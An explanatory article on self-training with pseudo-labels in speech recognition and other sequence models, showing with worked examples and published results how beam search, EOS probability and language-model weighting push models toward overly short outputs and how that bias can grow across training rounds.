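# How self-training on a model's own labels can amplify its biases, with the preference for short outputs as the example

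## What self-training is and when it is used

Self-training is a machine learning method in which a model trains on labels that it or an earlier version of it produced. Engineers use it when inputs are cheap but labels are expensive. Speech recognition is a typical case. Thousands of hours of recordings are easy to collect, but a speech recogniser normally learns from recordings with transcripts, which people have to write. With self-training, a recogniser that has learned from a hundred hours of human-transcribed speech transcribes several hundred hours more, and a new recogniser trains on both sets.

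Such a transcript is a *pseudo-label*, a model output used as the training target for an input with no human label. *Trusted labels* come from people or from some other reliable check outside the model. The *teacher* is the model that produces the pseudo-labels, and the *student* is the model trained on them. They may be the same model.

In self-training, the student often ends up more accurate than the teacher, even though it can learn the teacher's mistakes. Some of those mistakes disappear during training, but others grow from round to round. A preference for short outputs can grow this way. A recogniser that stops transcribing too early may stop even earlier after training on its own transcripts.

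### The procedure

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, describe the usual loop:

1. Train a model on the trusted labels.
2. Run the model on the unlabelled inputs.
3. Keep the outputs that pass some test, most often a confidence threshold, as pseudo-labels. Leave the other inputs unlabelled for now.
4. Train a new model on the trusted labels and the pseudo-labels together.
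5. Return to step 2, and stop when no inputs remain or no output passes the test.

Step 3 is a *selection step*, a term for anything between producing outputs and training on them that favours some outputs over others. The threshold is hard to set because a low one lets in wrong labels, while a high one relies heavily on the model's confidence scores, which may be skewed if the model has seen few labelled examples.

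For step 4, Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2019), in *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, use an objective with two parts, which training makes as large as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid u_j)$$

The first sum runs over the $n$ recordings that have trusted transcripts, where $x_i$ is a recording and $y_i$ its transcript. The second runs over the $m$ recordings that have only pseudo-labels, where $u_j$ is a recording and $\hat{y}_j$ its pseudo-label. $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to transcript $y$ for recording $x$, and its logarithm is the *log-likelihood*. The second sum has the same form as the first and doesn't mark any pseudo-label as doubtful, so a wrong pseudo-label counts as much as a correct one.

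Many versions put a weight on the second sum. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, keeps the weight at zero early in training, when the pseudo-labels are worst, and then raises it in steps to 3. The weight matters because unlabelled examples usually far outnumber labelled ones. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, give an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. If 500 of the pictures have trusted labels and the network trains on batches of 100, an average batch contains one trusted label and 99 pseudo-labels.

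Pseudo-labels can be hard or soft. Suppose a network gives a picture a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog. The *hard label* is just "cat". The *soft label* is the pair of percentages, which preserves the network's uncertainty. Lee uses hard labels, but Arazo and colleagues found that soft labels worked better.

Methods also differ in how often the labels change. Kahn and colleagues produce theirs once, before the student starts training. Arazo and colleagues refresh them after each pass through the data, and Lee does so after every update of the network's weights. Lee's schedule is an example of *on-policy labelling*, in which the student is its own teacher at every step. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition via Local Prior Matching* that any improvement in the model then benefits the labels immediately, but a bad update also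 harms them immediately, and training can become unstable.

### When the label is a sentence

In speech recognition a label is a whole sentence, whereas in image classification it comes from a short fixed list. The recogniser writes the sentence one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Kahn and colleagues' recogniser had 5,000 tokens. At each step the recogniser computes a probability for every possible next token, given the recording and the tokens so far. The output ends when the model emits the *end-of-sentence token*, or EOS. The model therefore predicts the length of a transcript as well as its words, and it can get the length wrong.

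A candidate transcript for a recording is a *hypothesis*. There are too many possible hypotheses to score them all, so recognisers use *beam search*, which extends only the few best partial outputs at each step and returns the highest-scoring complete ones. Hsu and colleagues give an example with a beam of four. The speaker said "she walked very fast after she left the house". A recogniser trained on 100 hours of speech ranked "she looked very thought after she left the house" first, and a version with "looked very fat" second.

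A *language model* helps with mistakes like these. Here the term means a model that assigns probabilities to text without reference to any recording. Hsu and colleagues' language model gave the true sentence a log-probability of about −34, the "fat" version −39 and the "thought" version −48, where a number closer to zero means a more probable sentence. It would have ranked the "fat" version above the "thought" version, but it could not have shown that the "fat" version was also wrong, since "she looked very fat" is good English. During beam search, recognisers often combine the language model's score with a score for how well the text matches the sound.

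The usual measure of success is the *word error rate* (WER), which is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions in a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct one. The "thought" hypothesis gets two of nine words wrong, a WER of 22%. If the recogniser had written only "she walked very fast", all four words would have been right, but the five missing words would have made the WER 56%.

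### Why it usually helps

Kahn and colleagues tested self-training on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, using 100 hours with transcripts and 360 hours without. Self-training lowered the word error rate on clean test recordings from 8.06% to 6.46%. A model trained on the true transcripts of all 460 hours reached 4.23%, so the pseudo-labels produced about 42% of the improvement that human transcripts would have.

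Self-training can help partly because of the shape of the data. Lee tested pseudo-labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with 600 labelled images they reduced the error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee argues that images of the same digit form clumps. Training a network on its own most probable answers makes its predictions more certain, and they can be certain for nearly every image only if the boundary between two digits moves into the gaps between clumps. This is an improvement if the clumps match the classes. Otherwise there is no particular reason to expect an improvement, and Amini and colleagues cite cases in which unlabelled data made no difference.

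The other part is outside information. Amini and colleagues state that a classifier that labels the whole unlabelled pool at once and retrains on the result would only reproduce its own performance. Kahn and colleagues found some improvement without outside information, but more with it. Their starting recogniser, tested without a language model on clean development recordings, had a WER of 14.0%. Students trained on the recogniser's unaided output reached 12.3%, and students trained on labels from a careful beam search with a language model reached 9.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from what the language model had learned from some 13,500 books.

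### Random errors and systematic errors

That smaller part still needs explaining, because the students had a lower WER than the unaided labels they were trained on, which had a WER of 14.5%. The likely reason is that many of the label errors were scattered. Suppose a recogniser transcribes "fast" as "fat" in one recording, "last" in another and "vast" in a third. These *random errors* each pull the student in a different direction, while the correct transcripts of "fast" all pull it in the same one. Now suppose the recogniser drops the final words of every long sentence. The student then learns from every long recording that EOS comes early, and more recordings only reinforce this *systematic error*.

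Neural networks can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every correctly labelled one, and the best network still classified 91% of test images correctly. About ten of every 100 random labels land on each of the ten digits, so the true digit keeps a small but consistent lead, with about 11 labels against ten for each other digit. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a matching result for certain networks. If errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes, these networks approach the best achievable accuracy with enough data, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 90%, the point where the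 true label loses its lead.

Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, this time with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy held up until the most common false label was almost as frequent as the true one. This suggests that the number of wrong labels matters less than whether one wrong label is nearly as common as the right one.

Pseudo-labels are a harder case than any of these experiments. Rolnick and colleagues let the errors depend on the class of an image but never on the image itself. A teacher's errors do depend on the input. For example, it may fail in the same way each time on long recordings or certain accents. Statisticians call such errors "not at random", and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes them as harder to repair than random errors. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That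 Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) explains that the effects of random wrong labels tend to cancel within a training batch, but a network can learn wrong labels that have a consistent relationship to the input.

The most direct comparison between a model's own errors and random ones comes from *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned a task on numbers of up to ten digits from correct answers. It then trained on its own answers for numbers of 11 to 18 digits, over eight rounds. For 19-digit numbers, the experimenters replaced some of the answers with random numbers of the same length, and performance stayed robust with up to 80% replaced. Biases in the model's own answers did more damage than random replacements at a similar level of accuracy. The contrast was milder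 for heart scans in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026). There, a network that outlines structures in ultrasound images lost more quality from systematic label errors than from random ones, although it coped fairly well when the systematic error was an incomplete outline.

### From Scudder to "confirmation bias"

The promise and the problem of self-training have both been apparent since the method was first studied. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown signal in noise. When a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher's answers with the machine's own output and found that the machine never reaches the best detector, but does almost as well in any practical case.

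Thirty years later, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) applied the idea to words with two meanings, such as "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in a large body of text. Yarowsky labelled the occurrences near the word "life" as living plants and those near "manufacturing" as factories, which covered 2% of the total. A classifier trained on these examples found further clues, such as "species" and "equipment", and used them to label more occurrences, and the cycle was repeated. Over twelve such words, the best version averaged 96.5% accuracy, slightly above a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. The process mostly corrected itself, because an example went back to the unlabelled pool when later evidence weakened its label, but Yarowsky warned that some strong clues could become "entrenched" with the wrong meaning.

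Lee's 2013 paper brought the approach to deep neural networks in a form simple enough to add to almost any of them. Arazo and colleagues later studied how it fails and adopted the term *confirmation bias*, which in psychology describes people's tendency to look for evidence that they are right. A network with this bias fits its own wrong pseudo-labels, grows more confident in them and so becomes harder to correct. On CIFAR-10, they tracked the network's certainty only on the images it got wrong, and this certainty rose sharply during training.

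How much harm this did depended on the starting point. With 4,000 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling had an error of 11.4%, against 19.3% for a network that used the labelled images alone. With 500 labelled images, pseudo-labelling did worse, with an error of 52.4% against 43.6%. The comparison is rough because the label-only network had extra help from data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and was tested on different images, so the loss at 500 labels may look larger than it was. Still, Amini and colleagues report a theoretical result that fits the general picture. For a simple class of models, self-training comes close to the best possible classifier if the first teacher's error is below a fixed level.

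### Where it is used now

The speech results above date from 2019 and 2020, which is old for this field. Such work was needed because commercial speech recognition supported fewer than 150 of the more than 6,000 spoken languages, by Hsu and colleagues' count. In 2022, Amini and colleagues described a range of self-training methods for speech, many of which check pseudo-labels against knowledge of the language, such as which sound patterns it allows.

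In computer vision, engineers use self-training to adapt a system to conditions that its labelled data did not cover. For example, a detector that learned to find cars in clear weather may have to find them in fog, where no one has labelled the images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) surveys this work and lists self-training among the main approaches. It also warns that pseudo-labels, the labels a model generates for its own training, inherit biases in the original annotations, such as boxes drawn too tightly. Self-training can amplify these biases, the survey explains, because noisy labels distort what the detector learns, and the detector then produces noisier labels.

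Language models go through the same loop in *post-training*, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a score or check selects among them, and the model trains on the selected answers. The check may be a trusted one, such as a program that runs the model's code, or it may be the model's own judgement of its answers. In the second case, the model being trained supplies both the labels and the selection step.

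## Why sequence models score short outputs too highly

A model that writes one token at a time also gives every complete output a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an output $y$ of $m$ tokens, the last of them EOS,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the input, such as a recording or a sentence to translate. Every factor is less than 1, so each added token lowers the product. In logarithms the product becomes a sum of negative numbers, and a longer output has more of them. A long output therefore tends to have a lower total than a short one, whether or not it is the better answer. Choosing outputs by their totals produces a *length bias*, in this case a systematic tendency towards outputs that are too short.

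### A short and a long transcript

Suppose a speaker says eleven words, each one token, and the recogniser gives every token in the correct transcript a probability of 0.8. With EOS, that transcript has 12 tokens. At the fourth step, the recogniser gives the remaining 0.2 to EOS. A hypothesis that stops there has 4 tokens: the first three words and EOS.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token |
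|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, cut off | 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 | −2.28 | −0.57 |
| 12 tokens, correct | 0.8¹² = 0.069 | −2.68 | −0.22 |

The recogniser gives the correct fourth word four times the probability of stopping, yet the truncated transcript is about 1.5 times as probable as the complete one. After the third word, the truncated transcript has only one more token, EOS, with a probability of 0.2. The complete transcript has nine more tokens, and although each is probable, the product of their probabilities is only 0.13. If the utterance were longer and 20 tokens remained, the product would be about 0.01, and the truncated transcript would be more probable even with an EOS probability of 2%.

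Dividing each total by the number of tokens reverses the order, because the tokens of the complete transcript are on average much more probable.

### Winning a ranking without being common

If the recogniser drew each token at random according to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*, it would produce the three-word transcript only about one time in ten. So none of this means that short transcripts are likely overall.

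A short output can be more probable than any single long output even if the model rarely samples short ones, because there are far fewer possible short outputs than long ones. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to one three-word reply and spreads the other 99% evenly over 10,000 longer replies. Each longer reply then has a probability of about 0.01%. The short reply is about 100 times as probable as any one of them, but about 99 of every 100 sampled replies are long.

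*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar example with coins. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads. That sequence has a probability of about 0.08%, while the many sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of more than 53%.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, checked this on machine translation. They trained models to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English, and compared the lengths of sampled, beam search and human translations. The sampled translations matched the human ones reasonably well in length, while the beam search translations were usually shorter. Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for each held-out input. Depending on the language pair, the samples included at least one empty translation for 7% to 29% of these inputs,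 and an average of 1.2 where there were any.

The length bias therefore appears when a system ranks whole outputs by total probability. Self-training for speech usually does this, because the teacher's pseudo-label is normally the top hypothesis from a beam search.

### How stopping early limits every longer output

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, trace the preference for short outputs to *label bias*, which results from the way these models normalise their probabilities. At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the probabilities of all the ways to finish a given opening also add up to 1. If the model has given an opening too much probability, later steps can only divide that probability among the possible endings, not reduce the total.

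Murray and Chiang give the example of a model that translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word and has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. Three nouns fit equally well after "a" ("helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird"), so each of those phrases has a probability of 0.2. Only "autogyro" fits after "an", so "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.4 and is the most probable phrase, even though "a" was the more probable first word.

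The end-of-sequence token (EOS) is the extreme case of an opening with only one ending, because nothing can follow it. An output that stops keeps the probability it has at that point, while one that continues loses some with every further token. A longer output therefore scores higher only if, after these losses, it is still more probable than the output that stopped early.

In Murray and Chiang's example, the correct translation is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", which their system splits into 12 tokens. The empty translation, which contains only EOS, has a log-probability of −10.1, or about one in 24,000. A translation with a lower total cannot be the highest-scoring output, and the correct one falls below −10.1 by the third decoding step.

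Murray and Chiang describe this as a budget the model has to set at the start. Counting EOS, the sentence has 13 tokens, so its tokens would need an average probability of about 46% to keep the total log-probability above −10.1. In a 40-token sentence, they would need about 78%. Even a good translation model can't be that certain of every word, because most sentences have several acceptable translations and the model has to divide the probability among them.

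Eikema and Aziz object to the term "label bias" here. In its original sense, it affects models that make decisions before receiving the whole input, as in the helicopter example, whereas a modern translation model has the whole source sentence from the start. Murray and Chiang acknowledge this difference but point out that such a model can still overestimate the probability of a translation's opening. The threshold set by EOS follows from the arithmetic whether or not the term applies.

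### What an exact search found

Beam search examines only a tiny part of the possible outputs, so for years nobody knew which translation a model scored as most probable. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found it with an exact search. Their algorithm extends one partial translation at a time and abandons it as soon as its log-probability drops below that of the best complete translation so far. Further tokens can only lower the log-probability, so an abandoned translation could never have become the best one. This property, which also causes length bias, makes the exact search feasible.

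They ran exact search with a transformer on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German test set from 2015. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search with a width of ten scored 30.3, while exact search scored 2.1. The output of exact search was only 6% as long as the human translations.

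The problem was worst for sentences longer than 40 tokens, for which the model almost always scored the empty translation highest. A larger and better model still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of the sentences, so better training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The bias also affects non-empty outputs. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring translations were only 30% to 50% as long.

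In their most informative test, they searched for the most probable translation of the same length as the human one. This search was slower and finished for 48% of sentences. On those sentences, its translations scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search and 27.2 for exact search with no length requirement. This suggests that total probability is a good guide among outputs of the right length, and that the problem comes from comparing outputs of different lengths.

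### Why a wider beam makes outputs worse

Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of Stahlberg and Byrne's sentences, and these misses kept its output usable. In Murray and Chiang's rowing example, the end-of-sentence token (EOS) ranks 622nd among the possible first tokens. A beam of ten discards it immediately, which rules out the empty translation. A beam of 1,000 keeps the empty translation, which ends up with the highest probability because the longer hypotheses lose probability with every token.

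Murray and Chiang measured the effect on a Russian–English system. With a beam of 10, the system scored 24.9 BLEU and its translations were 90% as long as the human ones. With a beam of 150, the score was 22.5 and the length 81%. With a beam of 1,000, the score fell to 3.7, the length fell to 31%, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. On sentences of up to ten words, the widest beam lowered the score by less than two points, as one would expect if short translations are the main cause of the drop.

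Another cause is that a wider beam makes a multilingual translation model produce more output in the wrong language, according to *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024).

*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) notes that a beam of about three to five typically still beats *greedy search*, the narrowest beam, which keeps only the most probable token at each step. Too narrow a beam can even cause truncation. In *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026), a translation system for a Mexican language sometimes stopped in the middle of a word. The complete word had the higher total, but the beam dropped it before scoring its later tokens. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 removed the truncations from the developers' test set of short inputs.

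### Why EOS has so much probability at the first step

An empty output would rarely outscore longer ones if EOS had a low enough probability as the first token. A translation model's training data contains no empty translations, so EOS should be among the least probable first tokens. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) found two reasons why it isn't.

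One cause is *label smoothing*, a common training technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident. It sets the target probability of the correct token to 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. In a German–English model, this lowered the average log-probability per token of the correct translation from −0.40 to −0.51. The difference is small for one token but adds up over a sentence. For a translation of 20 tokens, the total is −8.0 without smoothing, just above the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, the total is −10.2, below the empty translation's −9.41.

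Label smoothing explains only part of the problem, since 43% of this model's translations were empty even without it, against 52.5% with it. (Shi and colleagues used a beam of 512 and 200 test sentences for each language pair.)

The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same EOS token, which the network represents by a single list of numbers whatever the sentence's length. Learning that EOS is right after eight words, or 15, or 30, therefore also raises its probability at lengths where it never occurs in training. To test this, Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end token. In the German–English model, the log-probability of ending immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. But the translations still averaged only 74% of the human length, so much of the preference for short outputs remained.

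Uncertainty about length also contributes to the problem. English and German translations vary more in length for a given source sentence than Chinese and Japanese ones do, and the English–German models produced far more empty outputs. When Shi and colleagues filtered the English–German training data to keep only the most common half of the target lengths for each source length, the share of empty translations fell from 42.5% to 1%.

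This matters for self-training because a teacher that stops too early adds such pairs, with a long input and a short label, to the training data.

### Is the model at fault, or the search for the most probable output?

Eikema and Aziz argue that these findings reflect the search more than the model. The most probable output, or *mode*, is a poor summary of a distribution spread over thousands of outputs. In their tests, 1,000 samples covered on average 16% to 58% of the probability for inputs like those in training, and less than 10% for other test sentences. For many inputs, all 1,000 samples were different. They consider the mode essentially arbitrary when probability is spread so thinly.

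One paper suggests choosing the output most similar to the others, a method called *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. The system draws a set of samples, 30 in the paper's tests, compares each with all the rest, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it scores badly however high its probability.

For Sinhala and Nepali, where training data was scarce, the method beat beam search on the standard test sentences, averaging 26.0 against 24.3 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations. For German it scored lower than beam search, 34.4 against 37.1. Single random samples did worse than beam search in both cases, so high probability is some guide to quality, even if the most probable translation is not the best.

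*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfect model can have a useless mode, or most probable output. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a small share of the training examples instead have one of ten bad outputs, such as an empty string, a good translation remains the most probable output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But the abstract of a scientific paper could be written in perhaps $2^{100}$ equally good ways, each with so little probability that a bad output becomes the mode even if only one example in a trillion is bad. A model that has learned this data perfectly will almost never produce a bad output when sampling, but an exact search for the most probable output will return one every time.

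The two views are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Shi and colleagues' results with end tokens show that part of the probability on empty outputs is a real error in the model, and Eikema and Aziz's samples show that the error is very small. But an error that would affect perhaps one sampled output in a thousand can affect half of the outputs when they are chosen by highest total probability.

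### Repairs during decoding

Two simple corrections change the score by which beam search ranks hypotheses. With $s(y)$ for the total log-probability and $m$ for the number of tokens, they are

$$s_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{s(y)}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_{\text{bonus}}(y) = s(y) + \gamma m$$

One correction, *length normalisation*, ranks outputs by their average score per token. Another adds a fixed *per-token bonus* $\gamma$ to the score. In the example with 4 and 12 tokens, normalisation ranks the complete transcript first. Any bonus above 0.05 does the same, because the complete transcript's eight extra tokens then add more than the 0.40 by which it trailed.

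Normalisation and the bonus worked about equally well overall in Murray and Chiang's tests. On the Russian–English system with a beam of 1,000, normalisation raised BLEU from 3.7 to 25.3 and the bonus raised it to 25.7. Both also beat the uncorrected system at narrower beams, and their scores hardly changed with beam width.

The bonus has to be tuned. Murray and Chiang start from a guess, translate about 1,000 sentences that have human translations, raise $\gamma$ if the output is too short, lower it if the output is too long, and repeat. With a beam of 10, they arrived at 0.35 for English–French and 1.20 for French–English, although the two systems had the same design and training data. On the Russian–English and German–English systems, varying $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.2 changed BLEU by more than 4.5 points. In self-training the model changes from round to round, so a bonus tuned for the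 first teacher may not work for the next.

Too large a bonus makes the system generate outputs that are too long. A token raises the total score whenever its log-probability is above $-\gamma$. With a bonus of $\gamma = 0.7$, that includes every token with a probability above about 50%. If the model keeps repeating a phrase with high confidence, each repetition raises the score, which can grow without limit.

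Length normalisation can score long outputs too highly. Suppose the recogniser in the example finishes the eleventh word, starts repeating itself with a probability of 5%, and continues for another 50 tokens with a probability of 95% each. The total log-probability drops from −2.68 to about −8.2, but the average per token improves from −0.22 to −0.13, so the looping transcript scores higher. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found that length-normalised beam search produced very long outputs with recent open language models. The other decoding methods they tried, including several kinds of sampling, gave outputs of similar length to one another.

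Normalisation also doesn't address bad outputs of ordinary length. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a translation system that sometimes copies its input. The copy is about as long as a real translation, so dividing by length barely changes how the two rank. On Stahlberg and Byrne's subset of sentences, exact search with normalisation produced translations of about the right length and scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search of width ten. They conclude that normalisation corrects the length but leaves the underlying fault in the model.

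Both corrections also complicate the search. With the plain total, the search can stop once a complete hypothesis outscores all the partial ones, because extending those can only lower their scores. With either correction, a partial hypothesis can still end up with a higher score, so the search needs another stopping rule.

### Large language models

The translation results date from 2018 to 2020, when the models were far smaller than today's. In 2023, Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained further on instructions or conversations. Across 1,000 prompts, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% with the original model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the drop to the further training, in which every prompt had a full response.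 The most probable reply was most likely to be empty for open-ended questions, and was often a proper answer for questions with a single factual answer.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct but points the same way. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, studied *sharpening*, a shift of probability towards the outputs that a model already favours. They raised the probability of every complete output to a power $\alpha$ and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

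$$P_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

In the earlier example, setting $\alpha = 4$ makes the truncated transcript about five times as probable as the complete one, up from 1.5 times.

Earlier methods tried to sample from this distribution and improved scores on mathematics problems. Talwar and colleagues showed that these methods don't reach it with a realistic amount of computing. When they trained models to match the distribution closely, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open model without instruction training, collapsed into overly short answers. The earlier methods had avoided this because they only approximated the distribution, much as a narrow beam search keeps a translation system from finding the overly short outputs it scores highly.

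The instruction-trained version of the same model didn't collapse, and it scored 78.4% on a set of 500 competition problems, the best result of any method tested. Talwar and colleagues suggest that training on conversations teaches a model how long an answer should be, which is consistent with the difference between LLaMA and its two descendants. But Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, found that high-probability outputs were biased towards brevity in instruction-trained models too, and that answers became shorter when they used sequence probability as the training reward.

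## How early stopping and language-model scores reinforce each other in speech recognition

Speech recognisers often use a language model to help choose a transcript, and this makes truncation more likely. Both models tend to score short transcripts too highly, and the language model can't correct for missing speech because its score doesn't depend on how much of the recording the transcript covers.

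Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, give an example in which the speaker read out a 15-word sentence beginning "chase is nigeria's registrar". These are the log-probabilities of the full sentence and of three incomplete versions:

| Transcript | Language model | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | −108.5 | −34.5 |
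| First five words replaced by "in" | −64.6 | −19.9 |
| First four words only | −40.6 | −31.2 |
| Empty | −3.5 | −12.5 |

Both models gave the full sentence the lowest score and the empty transcript the highest. A beam search of width 100, using both scores, returned the version without the opening. Narrower beams had this problem less often because they dropped such transcripts during the search, as in machine translation.

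Chorowski and Jaitly corrected this with a *coverage* term. For each token it writes, their recogniser spreads a fixed amount of attention over short slices of the recording. A slice counts as covered once it has received enough attention in total, and the search adds a bonus for each covered slice. A truncated transcript leaves many slices uncovered, so its bonus is smaller. The advantage over a bonus for every token is that repeating a phrase adds nothing if the attention returns to the same slices.

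Other systems had the same problem. *An analysis of incorporating an external language model into a sequence-to-sequence model* (2017) calls truncation a common failure of recognisers that write their output token by token. In *Improving Tail Performance of a Deliberation E2E ASR Model* (2020), the combined system sometimes returned only the first few words, and this was severe with language models trained on large amounts of text.

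In all of these systems, a truncated transcript is one bad output with no further effect, because the recogniser doesn't train on it the way it would in self-training.

### Local prior matching

Hsu and colleagues introduced *local prior matching* in 2020 as a self-training method to transfer a language model's knowledge of English to a recogniser. For each unlabelled recording, the teacher uses beam search to generate $k$ transcripts, usually four. The student trains on all of them, with more weight on those that the language model scores as more probable.

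The weights come from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a transcript $y$ for a recording $x$ is proportional to a product of two factors:

$$P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{LM}}(y)\; p(x \mid y)$$

The factor $p_{\text{LM}}(y)$ is the language model's probability for the sentence. It is called the *prior* because it doesn't depend on the recording. The factor $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of hearing this particular recording if the speaker said $y$, and it measures how well the transcript fits the audio. Estimating it would take a model that generates speech from text. Hsu and colleagues avoided this by assuming that all $k$ transcripts fit the audio equally well. The factor then cancels, and the weight of each transcript is its language-model probability divided by the sum over the beam $B(x)$:

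$$w(y) = \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(y)}{\sum_{y' \in B(x)} p_{\text{LM}}(y')}$$

The method is "local" because it compares only the transcripts in the beam. With $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the student gives to a transcript, training minimises

$$-\sum_{y \in B(x)} w(y) \log q(y \mid x)$$

This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the weights.

For many beams, it is reasonable to assume that the candidate transcripts fit the audio equally well. The transcripts that Hsu and colleagues looked at sounded alike, and a reader could often pick out the wrong ones without hearing the audio. For example, "let her" and "led her" sound nearly the same, so the choice between them depends mostly on the rest of the sentence.

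The weights can be very uneven. In the earlier example of "she walked very fast after she left the house", the language model's score for the "fat" version was 9.04 higher than for the next best, the "thought" version. This makes the "fat" version about 8,400 times as probable under the language model, so it gets 99.99% of the weight. For this recording, the method works much like picking one pseudo-label by language-model score. After self-training, the four proposals were all sensible sentences and their scores were closer together. The correct transcript would then get about 9% of the weight, and "she walked very fast as she left the house" would get 63%.

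The language model has no influence when $k = 1$, because a single transcript gets a weight of 1 whatever its score. Hsu and colleagues tested several beam sizes with a safeguard against truncation. On LibriSpeech's clean development recordings, the student's WER was 11.09% with one transcript per recording, 9.34% with two and 9.00% with four, but it rose to 9.36% with 16. They suggest that wider beams let in worse transcripts that the language model scores more highly. The rise didn't occur when they used 860 hours of unlabelled speech instead of 360, so it may depend on the amount of data.

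### One step of the loop

The assumption of equal fit fails when one transcript is truncated. Suppose the beam for the same recording contains both the correct sentence and its first four words, "she walked very fast".

The language model's score for the full sentence was −34.14. Let the truncated one have a score of −22, an invented figure. The difference of 12.14 makes the truncated transcript about 187,000 times as probable, and its weight is

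$$w = \frac{e^{-22}}{e^{-22} + e^{-34.14}} \approx 0.999995$$

Under the full version of Bayes' rule, the fit to the audio could have outweighed the language model's preference for the truncated sentence. The recording would have to be more than 187,000 times as probable given the full sentence as given the truncated one, which is quite plausible because the truncated transcript leaves out more than half of the words in the recording. But the method treats both transcripts as fitting the audio equally well, so the full sentence gets about 0.0005% of the weight.

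Both transcripts start with the same four words, so training raises the probability of those words either way. The main effect on the recogniser is at the next token, where the transcripts differ and the training target is 99.9995% for EOS and 0.0005% for "after". If the recogniser had given EOS a probability of 2% there, almost all of the update would go towards raising that probability.

With on-policy labelling, this turns into a loop:

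1. The recogniser gives EOS slightly too much probability partway through a recording, and a truncated transcript gets into the beam.
2. The language model scores it above the complete transcripts.
3. Dividing by the sum over the beam turns that advantage into nearly all of the weight.
4. Training raises the probability of EOS at that point. The recogniser uses the same network for every recording, so EOS can become more probable at similar points elsewhere.
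5. The next beams contain more truncated transcripts, including some that stop even earlier, and the language model scores the shortest of these highest.

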